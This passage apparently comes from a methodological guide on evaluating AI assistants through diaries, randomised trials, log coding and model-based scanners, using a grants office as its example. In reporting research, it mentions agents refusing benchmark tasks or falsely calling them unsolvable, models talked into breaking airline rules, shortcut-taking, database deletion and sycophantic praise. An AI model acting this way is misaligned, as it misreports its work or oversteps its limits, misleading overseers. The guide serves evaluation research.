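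The usual measure of agreement divides, for each pair of observers, the number of problems both reported by the number that at least one reported. If one observer of the office's session lists eight problems, another lists seven, and three are on both lists, agreement is 3 / 12, or 25%. Across the studies that Hertzum and Jacobsen examined, agreement ranged from 5% to 65%, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. It tends to be lower when the observers have less in common, such as the users they watched or the tasks they set. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* reports an average of about 17% when studies hold little constant.

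Some of this disagreement may come from how problems are counted. "A omits the council grant" and "A's picture of the finances is incomplete" could count as one problem or two. Among the studies reviewed in MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, only one defined when two descriptions refer to the same problem. The office can settle this beforehand with a rule, for example that two notes match if they concern the same error in the same reply. The time on each segment makes the rule easy to apply.

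The remedy is for at least two people to analyse each recording separately and finish their lists of problems before they talk. If possible, they should work from a copy that hides the assistants' names. They then merge the lists and record how many observers reported each problem. A problem that only one observer noticed should stay on the list, because with a model the office can often check whether it is real. If one observer says that A invented an end date, anyone can open the application and look. A claim that the tester seemed confused is harder to check, so the number of observers who agree matters more.

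The office should also publish how closely the lists agreed before the discussion. Ramesh and colleagues, like Warren and colleagues, had two people code the material independently and then resolve their differences. The combined findings hide how much the two readings differed at first, and Ramesh and colleagues say they didn't calculate agreement. They also report that no new themes appeared after 12 interviews, but a different pair of coders might have kept finding more.

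Automatic analysis is tempting because independent observers are expensive. Wurgaft and colleagues transcribed their recordings by machine and used language models to turn each transcript into a diagram of the steps the person had tried. Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took each of them 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that rate, coding all 4,947 usable attempts would take one person 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the whole set in under two hours for $74. All seven models they tried agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best came fairly close. Newer models may do better, but the attempts were at a puzzle, which has a small set of possible moves, unlike a grants officer's spoken thoughts about tone. For now the office could reasonably use a model as a third observer and check its list against the recording, as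 it does with the other two observers' lists.

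## Diaries and randomised use over weeks

In a diary study, people record their use of a system at or near the time it happens, over days or weeks, so the entries concern work they had to do anyway. A think-aloud session lasts an hour or so and uses tasks chosen for it, but the grants office will use its assistant for months on whatever arrives, including in the rushed week before a panel meets.

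A diary also shows change over time. An assistant may seem better in its first week because it is new, which researchers call a novelty effect, or worse because nobody has learned how to prompt it yet. A single afternoon of testing can't separate either effect from the assistant's lasting qualities. In *Dear Diary*, Butler (2024) combined a three-week diary with a randomised trial of AI coding tools at a large software company. With sustained use, developers came to see the tools as more useful and enjoyable, but their trust in the code didn't change. Three weeks may be too short for novelty to fade, so the office should ask about trust and enjoyment separately and compare the answers week by week.

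### Designing the diary

The main decision is what triggers an entry. If people write one each time they use an assistant, the details are fresh, but busy people skip entries, probably starting with the dull ones. If they fill in a form at a fixed time, such as the end of the day, they are less likely to forget to do it but more likely to forget details from that morning. They can also record that they didn't use an assistant that day, so the blank day isn't mistaken for a forgotten entry.

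The third option is a signal, such as a phone alert at random times that asks what the person is doing. This records unremarkable use, but it interrupts people, and most alerts come when they aren't using an assistant. If someone uses one for 40 minutes of an eight-hour day, a random alert has a one in 12 chance of coming during use. Five alerts a day over 20 working days would produce only about eight entries about use.

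The office's staff can easily tell when they have finished a summary, so that is a good trigger. The form has to be short enough to fill in between two applications. This entry is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Summary of a youth theatre's application, 14 pages |
| Model | B |
| Reason for choosing it | Long application, and B seems better with those |
| Outcome | Wrong end date, otherwise fine |
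| What I did next | Corrected the date, then checked the budget against page 9 |

The last field is easy to leave out, but it depends less on mood than a satisfaction score does. A summary that went to the panel unchanged was good enough to use, whatever the person felt about it. The reason for choosing the model also matters, because it shows whether A and B got the same kind of work.

Payment can distort a diary. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked patients in China to fill in an online form every day for four weeks about their use of language models and their visits to doctors. Patients earned $10 for completing the interview and the whole study, plus $1.50 for each daily entry except on days when they wrote "No consultation today". This gave them a small reason to consult a model on days when they otherwise wouldn't have. The office should pay the same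 for an empty day, or count the diary as working time.

Reminders help keep people in the study. One of Cao's colleagues monitored the submissions and contacted anyone who had missed more than three days in a row. Even so, of the 42 people who started, seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded ten more because their entries were consistently too brief or irrelevant. Those exclusions are understandable in a study that relies on rich descriptions, but an office that does the same may lose its least satisfied users, because people who got little out of the models may have little to write.

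An exit interview fills in what short diary entries leave out. Cao and colleagues interviewed each patient for 30 to 90 minutes, using specific entries to prompt questions about decisions and ambiguous remarks.

### What diaries have found

The 25 patients who remained in Cao and colleagues' study wrote 587 entries, 8 to 28 each. Of these, 478 concerned only language models, 29 only clinicians and 80 both. The entries covered several stages of an illness, whereas a single session would have covered one at most. One woman with an inflamed ear asked two models about it and went to hospital when both recommended an examination. A patient with thyroid cancer used a model to compare three surgical options before her operation, and another asked about diet, sleep and exercise every day after hers. The researchers concluded that the models helped patients make decisions, prepare for appointments,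 cope emotionally and understand medical information, and that these uses often overlapped.

The entries can't show whether the models' advice was good. The patients were mostly young women, all of whom had used language models for health before, and the researchers had introduced them to the tools with sample questions. The study is therefore good evidence of what such patients do with models, but it only weakly indicates how often patients in general do the same.

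Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, studied ten people in their twenties who regularly used at least two models. For four days, participants made a diary entry each time they used a model, recording which model they used, why they chose it, the purpose, their satisfaction from 0 to 10 and their mood. They could also include the prompt. The researchers collected 129 entries, about three per person per day, and afterwards interviewed each participant for about half an hour.

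All ten participants had a main model and used others for checking, polishing or special needs. Four had the same main model at work and at home, three used theirs only for work, and three had a different one for each. Three people had chosen their main model largely on an early impression. One had found Claude "calm, concise, and clear" compared with ChatGPT and had trusted it for writing ever since. Three sometimes blamed their own prompts when a reply disappointed them, which can keep a model's failures out of the diary.

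Participants used different models for different tasks, which makes it hard to rank models from a diary. One of them used a fast, cheap model for casual questions and the strongest available for work, because correcting a weaker model's errors took more time. If both models got a satisfaction score of 8, the strong one's score would be for harder tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that four days were too few to show how people respond to new releases, price changes or models that get worse.

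*Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) describes a much longer protocol, lasting six to eight months. Workers often hide their use of AI from employers or play it down, so the researchers met them in groups of eight in a studio away from the workplace. Between meetings, participants did exercises from a 120-page workbook, such as annotating their old conversations, counting aspects of their own use, and comparing several models' replies to one prompt. The first group, eight master's students with internships or similar work, produced 30 hours of recorded meetings, 400 pages of notes and more than 600 donated conversations.

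With both notes and conversations, the researchers could compare what participants remembered with what they had typed. They found that participants had to break their work into pieces the model could process, and that prompting, checking and correcting then disrupted existing routines. Participants could also comment on drafts of the findings and contest them. The method takes months of effort from people who think about their AI use far more than most workers do, and that reflection may change how they use it. An office could borrow one exercise by having staff reread and annotate their own chat history once a month.

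### The missing denominator

Like a tester's notes, a diary shows only how often staff thought something was worth writing down. To work out how often it happened, the office also needs the number of uses, which it can get from the logs. Suppose staff keep a diary for four weeks and choose freely between A and B. The numbers below are invented.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the diary | 12 | 6 |
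| Diary entries | 20 | 10 |
| Uses in the logs | 200 | 50 |
| Uses without a diary entry | 180 | 40 |
| Of these, checked afterwards | 40, picked at random | 40 |
| Failures among those checked | 2 | 4 |
| Estimated failures in all | 12 + 180 × 2/40 = 21 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Estimated failure rate | 10.5% | 20% |

The diary has twice as many failures for A as for B, though failures make up 60% of the entries for each. The recorded failures come to 6% of all uses for A and 12% for B, so B looks worse. But staff will have missed some failures or not written them down, so a colleague compares a sample of the other summaries with their applications. This check roughly doubles both rates, and B still looks worse.

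The estimate for A is rough, since two failures in a sample of 40 are compatible with anywhere from 2 to 28 failures among the 180. That puts A's overall rate between 7% and 20%, so the assistants may be about equal. The logs may also be incomplete, because staff who use a personal account leave no record at the office.

Logs can't replace the diary, because it is hard to tell from a conversation whether the model helped. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed six months of conversations by about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, and used a language model to label whether each user had completed the task. When two people labelled a sample of the conversations, they agreed on only 62% of them. Someone who has used the model's output can record whether it helped in a few words in the diary's outcome field.

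The same logs show that an average can make people seem to have changed more than they have. Over the six months, Copilot users' messages became longer and more complex on average, but individuals changed much less. Most of the shift came from new users who differed from the earlier ones. From early on, frequent users had more successful conversations and did more complex work than occasional users. The data come from 2024 models, and the researchers could only guess who was new from three months without activity. But if the least keen diarists in an office dropped out after two weeks, average satisfaction would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. An office can avoid this by comparing each person's later entries with their own earlier ones.

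### Careful people can misjudge the effect

Even with complete logs, the office wouldn't know how the same work would have gone with the other assistant, or with none. People are often confidently wrong about this, as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found in a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long they would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The programmers worked on 246 tasks of about two hours each, usually recording their screens.

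The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

Both the estimate and the measurement relied on the developers' own reports. For the measurement, they recorded how long they spent on each task, and the researchers compared the times for the two groups of tasks. For the estimate, the developers had to imagine doing the same work without AI. A diary form should therefore ask "How many minutes did this take?" rather than "How much time did this save?"

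The result applies to experienced people on familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, and the researchers didn't claim that AI slows people down in general. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they didn't trust the second trial's results.

The second trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. For those ten, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. But some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without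 it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its own estimates are probably too low because the most promising tasks never entered the trial. TFD's reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), fits this explanation. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

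By the end of November 2026, METR had tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which all participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is an early research note on a single task, and the pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with none. But the grants office needs this kind of comparison, since it has already decided to use an assistant and only has to choose one.

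Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent told METR (2026) that AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR looked closely at seven people who had put the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls at Anthropic that October, staff put their speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

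Using logs to estimate how long work would have taken without AI doesn't solve the problem either. A METR researcher took 5,305 sessions that seven colleagues had run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model guess how long each task would have taken without AI. The resulting time savings were between 1.5 and 13 times, but the researcher regarded these figures as a soft upper limit and the true gain as substantially lower (METR, 2026).

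### Tossing a coin for each task

A single person can run a small version of METR's trial. Doctors sometimes do this with one patient, giving a drug and a placebo in random order. For a tester in the grants office who has to summarise new applications anyway, it takes five steps:

1. Write down the next application, with a guess at how many minutes it will take with A and with B.
2. Toss a coin once to choose the assistant.
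3. Do the work with that assistant. If it fails and you switch, note the switch, but keep the application under the assistant that the coin chose.
4. Fill in the diary form, adding the minutes spent and the number of corrections.
5. After a number of applications fixed in advance, compare the two groups.

The order of the first two steps matters, because a tester who already knows that B is next can leave a messy scan for later. For the same reason, the toss should cover every application as it arrives, not just those the tester chooses. It helps if a colleague prepares the random sequence and reveals one assignment at a time, so nobody can toss again after an unwelcome result. The guesses in the first step record the tester's expectations and give a rough measure of difficulty, which Becker and colleagues used to reduce noise in their estimate.

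The rule about switching is needed because testers will mostly abandon an assistant on hard applications. If the office moved those applications to the other assistant's total, the abandoned assistant would look faster. METR's first trial similarly kept each AI-allowed task in that group even if the developer chose not to use AI.

Suppose the tester finishes 40 applications, 20 with each assistant, and the ones done with assistant A take four minutes less on average. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the tester can shuffle the 40 labels in a spreadsheet a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least four minutes. The count estimates how often the coin flips would produce a gap that large if the assistants were equally fast. If the tester used blocks to keep the groups equal in size, the tester has to shuffle within those blocks.

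Sometimes it is better to toss a coin for each day, for instance when tasks overlap or an agent takes a while to set up. The tester pairs neighbouring days and tosses for which of the two goes to A. The unit is then the day, however many applications it contains. Twenty working days make ten pairs, and if A is faster in eight of them, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.11. A would have to be faster in nine to get below 0.05, with a p-value of 0.02. Tossing for each application usually provides more evidence for the same work.

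### Order, carry-over and knowing the name

If the tester used A for two weeks and then B for two weeks, B would benefit from what the tester had learned by then, or suffer if a deadline was near. Frequent random switching spreads these order effects over both assistants.

Carry-over is the effect of using one assistant on later work with the other, and frequent switching makes it worse. A prompt worked out with A in the morning will help with B in the afternoon, so the two will look more alike than they are. The tester may also remember an application's details, so no application should go to both assistants. Longer blocks reduce carry-over, particularly if the tester excludes results from the first day after each switch, but they leave very few blocks to compare. Four weekly blocks, two for each assistant, can be arranged in only six orders. Even if both of A's weeks were faster than both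 of B's, the two-sided p-value would be 2/6, or 0.33.

Familiarity with an assistant carries over from before the trial. Four people in the study by Pyo and colleagues sometimes stayed with a model because it already knew their background and explaining everything again to another was too much trouble. If A has months of the tester's conversations in its memory and B has none, the trial compares a familiar assistant with a new one. The office can start with a practice week that doesn't count, in which the tester learns B and gives both assistants the same notes about the fund. The practice week also lets some of the novelty wear off. If B's task times are still falling in the last week, the month's average underrates B.

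Testers know which assistant the coin has assigned, so their expectations can still affect the result. A tester who thinks little of B may give up on it sooner or leave its applications unfinished, so the office should count unfinished work for each assistant. METR's first trial measured a slowdown even though the developers expected AI to help, so wishful timekeeping is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out when a trial confirms what the tester expected.

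The office can make up for some of this by using measures that are hard to bias. It can check the tester's reported minutes against timestamps in the logs, and a colleague who doesn't know which assistant wrote a summary can count its errors. The results still apply mainly to the person who ran the trial. If the finance officer and the person who answers applicants' calls each run a trial, the office should look at the two results separately before averaging them, since A may suit one and B the other.

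## Turning failure notes into coded counts

The office now has session sheets, think-aloud transcripts, diary entries and a judge's written reasons, and many of them describe the same failure in different words. One note reads "thin on money", another "left out the council grant", and a third "had to look up who else is paying". Nobody can count the failures because it isn't clear which notes describe the same one.

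Social scientists have a similar problem with interviews and deal with it by coding, which means attaching labels from a written list to pieces of text. The office can do the same with its logs, the stored records of its sessions:

1. Read a sample of logs in full and describe every problem in free words.
2. Group the descriptions into categories.
3. Write a codebook, a list of the categories with definitions and examples.
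4. Have two people label a fresh sample independently.
5. Measure how far they agree, and revise the codebook where they don't.
6. Label the rest and count.

Suppose the office has logs of 200 summaries, 100 from each assistant, and staff marked 50 of them as needing rework and 150 as usable. (The whole example is invented.) A colleague removes the assistants' names before anyone starts reading.

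### Reading successes as well as failures

It is tempting to read only the 50 summaries that needed rework. The office instead picks 20 of those at random and 20 of the usable ones, and reads each beside its application. Two of the faults it finds are these:

| Fault | Among 20 that needed rework | Among 20 usable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a key fact | 11 | 3 |
| Opens by repeating the instruction | 13 | 14 |

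The repeated instruction is just as common in summaries that staff accepted as in those that needed rework, so the left-hand column alone would wrongly suggest that it was the main cause of rework. The right-hand column also shows that staff miss omissions. If 3 in 20 usable summaries omit a key fact, about 22 of all 150 usable summaries do, compared with about 28 of the 50 that needed rework. Nearly half of the omissions would then be in summaries that nobody complained about.

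The two estimates add up to about 50 omissions in 200 summaries, or 25%. Adding the columns of the table would give 14 in 40, or 35%, which is too high because summaries that needed rework make up half of the sample but only a quarter of the full set.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, suggests other ways to choose logs. Readers can sample logs of different lengths, look at tasks where the result varies between attempts, and take extra logs from rare but important groups. They should also read successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. Some logs need to be read in full, while for others reading the beginning and end is enough.

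Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make the case for this work with τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They ran 13 models on it and looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used two language models to judge whether each failure was the agent's fault, and checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

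The benchmark's score is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Dropping tasks that agents tend to fail was bound to raise the average, so the increase is only as convincing as the judgments that those 25 tasks were faulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about equally well, but the logs showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules about four times as often.

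Kirgis and colleagues accept that a better benchmark would, in theory, make all this reading unnecessary, but they argue that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut. They also argue against judging only by results, because a test is supposed to predict later behaviour, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the conditions. An assistant that copies the applicant's opening paragraph, for example, might pass on 30 tidy applications and then fail on the first one without such a paragraph. The office would see the copying if it compared the summary with the application, but not from the pass mark alone.

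### From free descriptions to a codebook

Open coding means describing problems in free words before any list of categories exists. The descriptions should stay close to the log. For example, "Says other funding is in place, but the application names £4,000 from the council" is a good description, but "Careless with money" is an interpretation that a second reader couldn't check.

The next step is to group the descriptions. The office could separate two kinds of failure if it would respond to them differently. For example, a missing funder might call for a clearer instruction, while an invented end date means somebody has to check every date, so "omits a key fact" and "states a fact the application lacks" become separate categories.

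Each category then needs a definition precise enough for someone who wasn't there when the office invented it. An entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | Omits a key fact |
| Definition | The application gives the sum requested, the end date, another source of funding or a partner organisation, and the summary leaves it out |
| Unit | The whole summary, marked once however many facts are missing |
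| Mark | "Other funding is in place", when the application names a council grant |
| Don't mark | No end date, when the application has none |
| Borderline | Names the council grant but not its amount: don't mark |

Borderline cases usually take the most work. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) coded 17,930 turns of conversation between people planning their careers and an agent running on GPT-4o, to see whether the agent had followed its instructions. They used the code "challenge" for turns in which the agent raises a doubt. The doubt has to come from the agent, so if the participant voices a worry and the agent asks to hear more, that is only a follow-up question. Coders also rated how certain each participant sounded from 1 to 5, using a scale defined by example sentences, from "maybe something with art, I really don't know" at 1 to a plain statement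 of intent at 5.

Coding can also reveal what a model rarely or never does, which is hard to notice in ordinary use. The agent's instructions were to avoid being overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions. It praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns (about a third, excluding brief openers such as "Great") and challenged them in 1.2%. Testers chatting with it might have noted the praise, but few would have written down that it failed to disagree.

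### Measuring agreement between two coders

Two people now label a fresh sample of 60 summaries, picked at random from the 160 that nobody has read. They work separately and don't discuss any summary until both have finished. For "omits a key fact", their labels come out like this:

| | Second coder marks it | Second coder doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder marks it | 12 | 3 | 15 |
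| First coder doesn't | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 17 | 43 | 60 |

They agree on 52 of 60 summaries, or 0.87. But two people who paid no attention to the summaries would also agree quite often, because most summaries have no omission and both coders mostly leave the box empty. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in three steps:

1. The first coder marks 15 of 60 summaries (0.25) and the second marks 17 (0.283). If they marked at these rates at random, both would mark the same summary 0.25 × 0.283 = 0.071 of the time.
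2. Both would leave it unmarked 0.75 × 0.717 = 0.538 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, about 0.61.
3. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available: (0.867 − 0.608) / (1 − 0.608) = 0.66.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, but there is no natural cutoff for good enough agreement. Nepal and colleagues describe 0.65 or more as substantial by the usual conventions. For Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, use 0.7 as a baseline for exploratory work and suggest 0.8 when the stakes are higher. The office's 0.66 falls between the first two thresholds, but with only 60 summaries its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.88, so there is little point in arguing about the exact threshold.

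The eight disagreements are more useful than the agreement score. If the second coder marked four summaries because they described a partner organisation without naming it, the codebook doesn't cover such cases, and the coders should agree on a rule and add it. Because that rule came from these 60 summaries, the coders need new ones to test it. Nepal and colleagues did this in two rounds. Two coders labelled the same 40 turns, compared their results and revised the codebook, then independently labelled 200 new turns. There, ten of the twelve things they coded reached a kappa of at least 0.65.

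The office can have both coders label 30 of the remaining 100 summaries with the revised codebook. If they agree well, they divide the last 70 between them, then relabel the first 100 so that every summary follows the same rules. The division should be random because, in the sample of 60, the first coder marked 25% of summaries and the second 28%. If one labelled all of A's work and the other all of B's, the difference between the coders would look like a difference between the assistants.

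Suppose the final count is 31 omissions in A's 100 summaries and 19 in B's 100. The office still has to estimate how much of that gap could be luck, using the methods in the section on small numbers of trials. If it got the idea that A omits more from the 40 logs used for open coding, it should test that idea on the other 160.

### When a failure is rare

If the two coders had disagreed on the same eight summaries but had agreed on marking only two and leaving 50 unmarked, they would still agree on 52 of 60. The first coder would have marked 5 summaries and the second 7, which would raise chance agreement to 0.82 and cut kappa to 0.26.

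Kappa falls because almost all of the agreement is now about summaries that neither coder marked. Two people who rarely mark anything will agree on most summaries by chance. Here the expected chance agreement is 0.82, which leaves only 0.18 above chance, and the eight disagreements use up most of that. The low value is partly an artefact of how rare the marks are, but it also reflects a real problem, because the coders agreed on only two of the ten summaries that at least one of them marked.

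This happened to Nepal and colleagues with "challenge", which had a kappa of only 0.34. They also reported a version adjusted for rarity, which was 0.86. For a yes-or-no label, the adjusted figure is twice the raw agreement minus one, so the coders agreed on 93% of turns. Both figures would arise if, out of 100 turns, one coder marked two as challenges and the other marked the same two and seven more. In that case, the coders would have disagreed because one had a much broader idea of what counts as a challenge, not because they were careless.

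The adjusted figure can overstate agreement. If one coder had marked seven turns and the other none, they would still have agreed on 93 of 100 turns and scored 0.86, without agreeing on a single challenge. A better figure to report with kappa is the share of all marks that the other coder also made, which is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks from both coders. In the office's original table it is 24/32, or 75%, and in the rare case it is 4/12, or 33%. It is simplest to publish the four counts for each category, so that readers can calculate any of these figures.

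When a failure is rare, the office can also add summaries that a search or a colleague has flagged as likely cases, so that the coders have more examples where they might disagree. The resulting kappa describes this enriched sample and will usually be higher than on ordinary summaries.

### Borrowing someone else's categories

The office could save time by starting from a published codebook. One of the best known is MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which covers systems of several language-model agents working together. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) gives its main figures. Cemri and colleagues built the list of failures from 150 traces (logs of complete runs) with expert human annotators, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.88. The list has 14 failure modes in three groups, which are system design, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify the result.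 The full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks.

The list is concrete enough for other teams to use. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied it to its own team's agents. The most common modes the paper lists were repeating earlier steps (15.7%), acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%) and disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%). Withholding information from another agent made up 0.8%. These are probably shares of all the failures found, because a run can fail in two ways at once, yet the six modes in the misalignment group add up to exactly the group's total of 32.3%. The percentages therefore don't show how many runs failed.

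People who borrow a codebook may not agree with each other as well as the people who built it did, so a borrowed codebook needs the same two-person check. Its categories may also be a poor match for the system being tested. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a practitioner can't tell from MAST which of its 14 failure modes a particular system is likely to show. Most of the modes about communication between agents wouldn't apply to an office with a single assistant, and MAST has no category for leaving out a council grant. The office can still use the list after its own open coding to check for something it overlooked.

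### Searching logs automatically

Two people can read 200 summaries but not 20,000, so for larger collections researchers use scanners, which are automated methods that search logs for a defined pattern using fixed rules or a language model. Dubois and colleagues describe this work in seven steps and illustrate them with a test of how well models solve Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges.

| Step | In the example |
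|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Find out whether anything makes the scores misleading |
| Prepare the logs | Remove empty and incomplete runs, which leaves 1,247 logs |
| Explore them | Read low-scoring runs and notice that some agents decline steps as "too dangerous" |
| Refine the question | Ask whether refusals are causing the failures, and list signs of a refusal |
| Develop a scanner | Have a language model sort each log into four categories |
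| Validate it | Compare its labels with a person's |
| Use the results | Count refusals for each model |

The first scanner searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it found a few refusals. When the researchers read more of the logs, they saw that models refused in varied language, especially across generations, and that some clear refusals contained none of the keywords, so a count from this scanner would have missed them.

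The researchers replaced the search with a scanner, a language model given definitions of four labels. The labels covered agents that earnestly tried to solve the task, refused at some point but made real progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused persistently and never attempted it. The scanner read whole logs, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In early trials it sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of classifying the log, so the researchers stated in the prompt that its job was to grade. The scanner also had to explain each label and cite the messages that supported it.

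A researcher then labelled a validation set by hand, reasoning that refusals are fairly objective. The scanner scored an F1 of 0.998 at detecting whether there was any refusal. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and drops if the scanner misses refusals or raises false alarms. Across all four categories, the scanner gave the right label 99.0% of the time. The comparison also revealed agents that abandoned a challenge and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken, so the researchers extended the definition of an indirect refusal to include them.

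This illustrates the method well but is weaker evidence that such scanners are 99% accurate. Only one person did the labelling, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. The claim that a challenge is unsolvable could be an honest mistake as well as a refusal, so the revised category is less objective than the first. The numbers also don't quite match. The guide says the validation set was a quarter of the data but gives its size as 400, and a quarter of 1,247 is about 312.

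Dubois and colleagues recommend stricter checks than their example uses. For subjective labels, they want several human labellers, who ideally know neither the scanner's output nor the result the researcher expects. A labeller who knows the scanner called a log a refusal will look for a refusal in it. The labellers should also receive logs that the scanner didn't flag. If the office checks only the summaries that a scanner flags as omitting a key fact, it will find the false alarms but none of the omissions the scanner missed.

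How much checking a scanner needs depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of finding agents that delete databases. Such cases are rare and a person can quickly confirm each one, so the scanner should miss as few as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. If the office wants to compare A's and B's omission rates, false alarms and misses both distort the comparison, particularly if the scanner makes more errors on one assistant's writing style.

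### Models as coders

A scanner built on a language model is in effect another coder, so the office can test it as it would test a person. Nepal and colleagues took the 200 turns that two people had labelled and used the items on which both agreed as an answer key. They gave four models the codebook and some worked examples, then tested them on other turns. Before seeing any scores, the researchers decided that a model would qualify for a code if its agreement with the key came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two people. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, a mid-priced model, qualified for ten of the twelve codes. The other two, "challenge" and another rare code, needed a more capable model.

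On "challenge", that stronger model reached a kappa of 0.85 against the key, while the two people reached only 0.34 with each other. This doesn't show that the model codes better than people, because the key left out every turn on which the two people disagreed, and those were presumably the hardest. The code is also so rare that the key can have included only a few challenges.

Choudhuri and colleagues coded 256 discussions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Another team had coded the same discussions by hand in 2023. Choudhuri's team used three models from different companies so that one company's blind spots wouldn't determine the result. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each read all the discussions and proposed codes, with quotations that a program checked against the original text. Two researchers, who had first coded 50 discussions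 without seeing any model's output, then edited the codes into a codebook. Finally, each model separately labelled all the discussions, and a label counted if at least two models gave it.

The three models agreed well with each other, with a median alpha of 0.77 in the simpler version of the method and 0.87 in a version where other models criticised their work. On 50 discussions that the researchers coded without seeing the models' labels, kappa between people and models was 0.79 and 0.85. The models matched the 2023 labels less closely, with an F1 of 0.71 to 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a single model working alone. Some of the mismatch arose because the new codes were finer than the old ones. The two people who coded the 50 discussions had also designed the method, so the 2023 labels are a more independent check, although the models may have seen them in training.

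Agreement between models can be misleading because they tend to make the same mistakes. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study by Kohli, who found that nine leading models used as judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. In the airline benchmark, the researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. The two models had 29 flagged tasks in common. At most 23 of these were among the researchers' 25, so both models flagged at least six tasks that the researchers considered sound, and counting votes would not have caught these errors.

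The researchers may have misjudged some tasks. They had seen the models' first verdicts before checking the tasks by hand, which may have swayed them. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, agreeing with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of 50. The kappa was 0.64, so two careful human teams agreed about as well as the office's two coders did.

Models also do worse when the codes are specific and the logs are long. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested whether models could label whole debates between agents directly from a list of errors. They sometimes recognised broad categories, such as a failure to reach consensus, but were unreliable on specific ones, especially at tracing an error to the turn where it began and deciding whether a later reply had repaired it. Nepal and colleagues gave their models one turn at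 a time with the two turns before it. That is a much easier task, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that judging logs with language models brings back all the problems of judging the original task. They answer that recognising a particular behaviour in a fixed passage is far easier than carrying out a long task, and that an imperfect signal is still useful. These results support their answer for short passages and clear definitions, but give less reason for confidence about long runs, a problem discussed in the section on documenting a long run.

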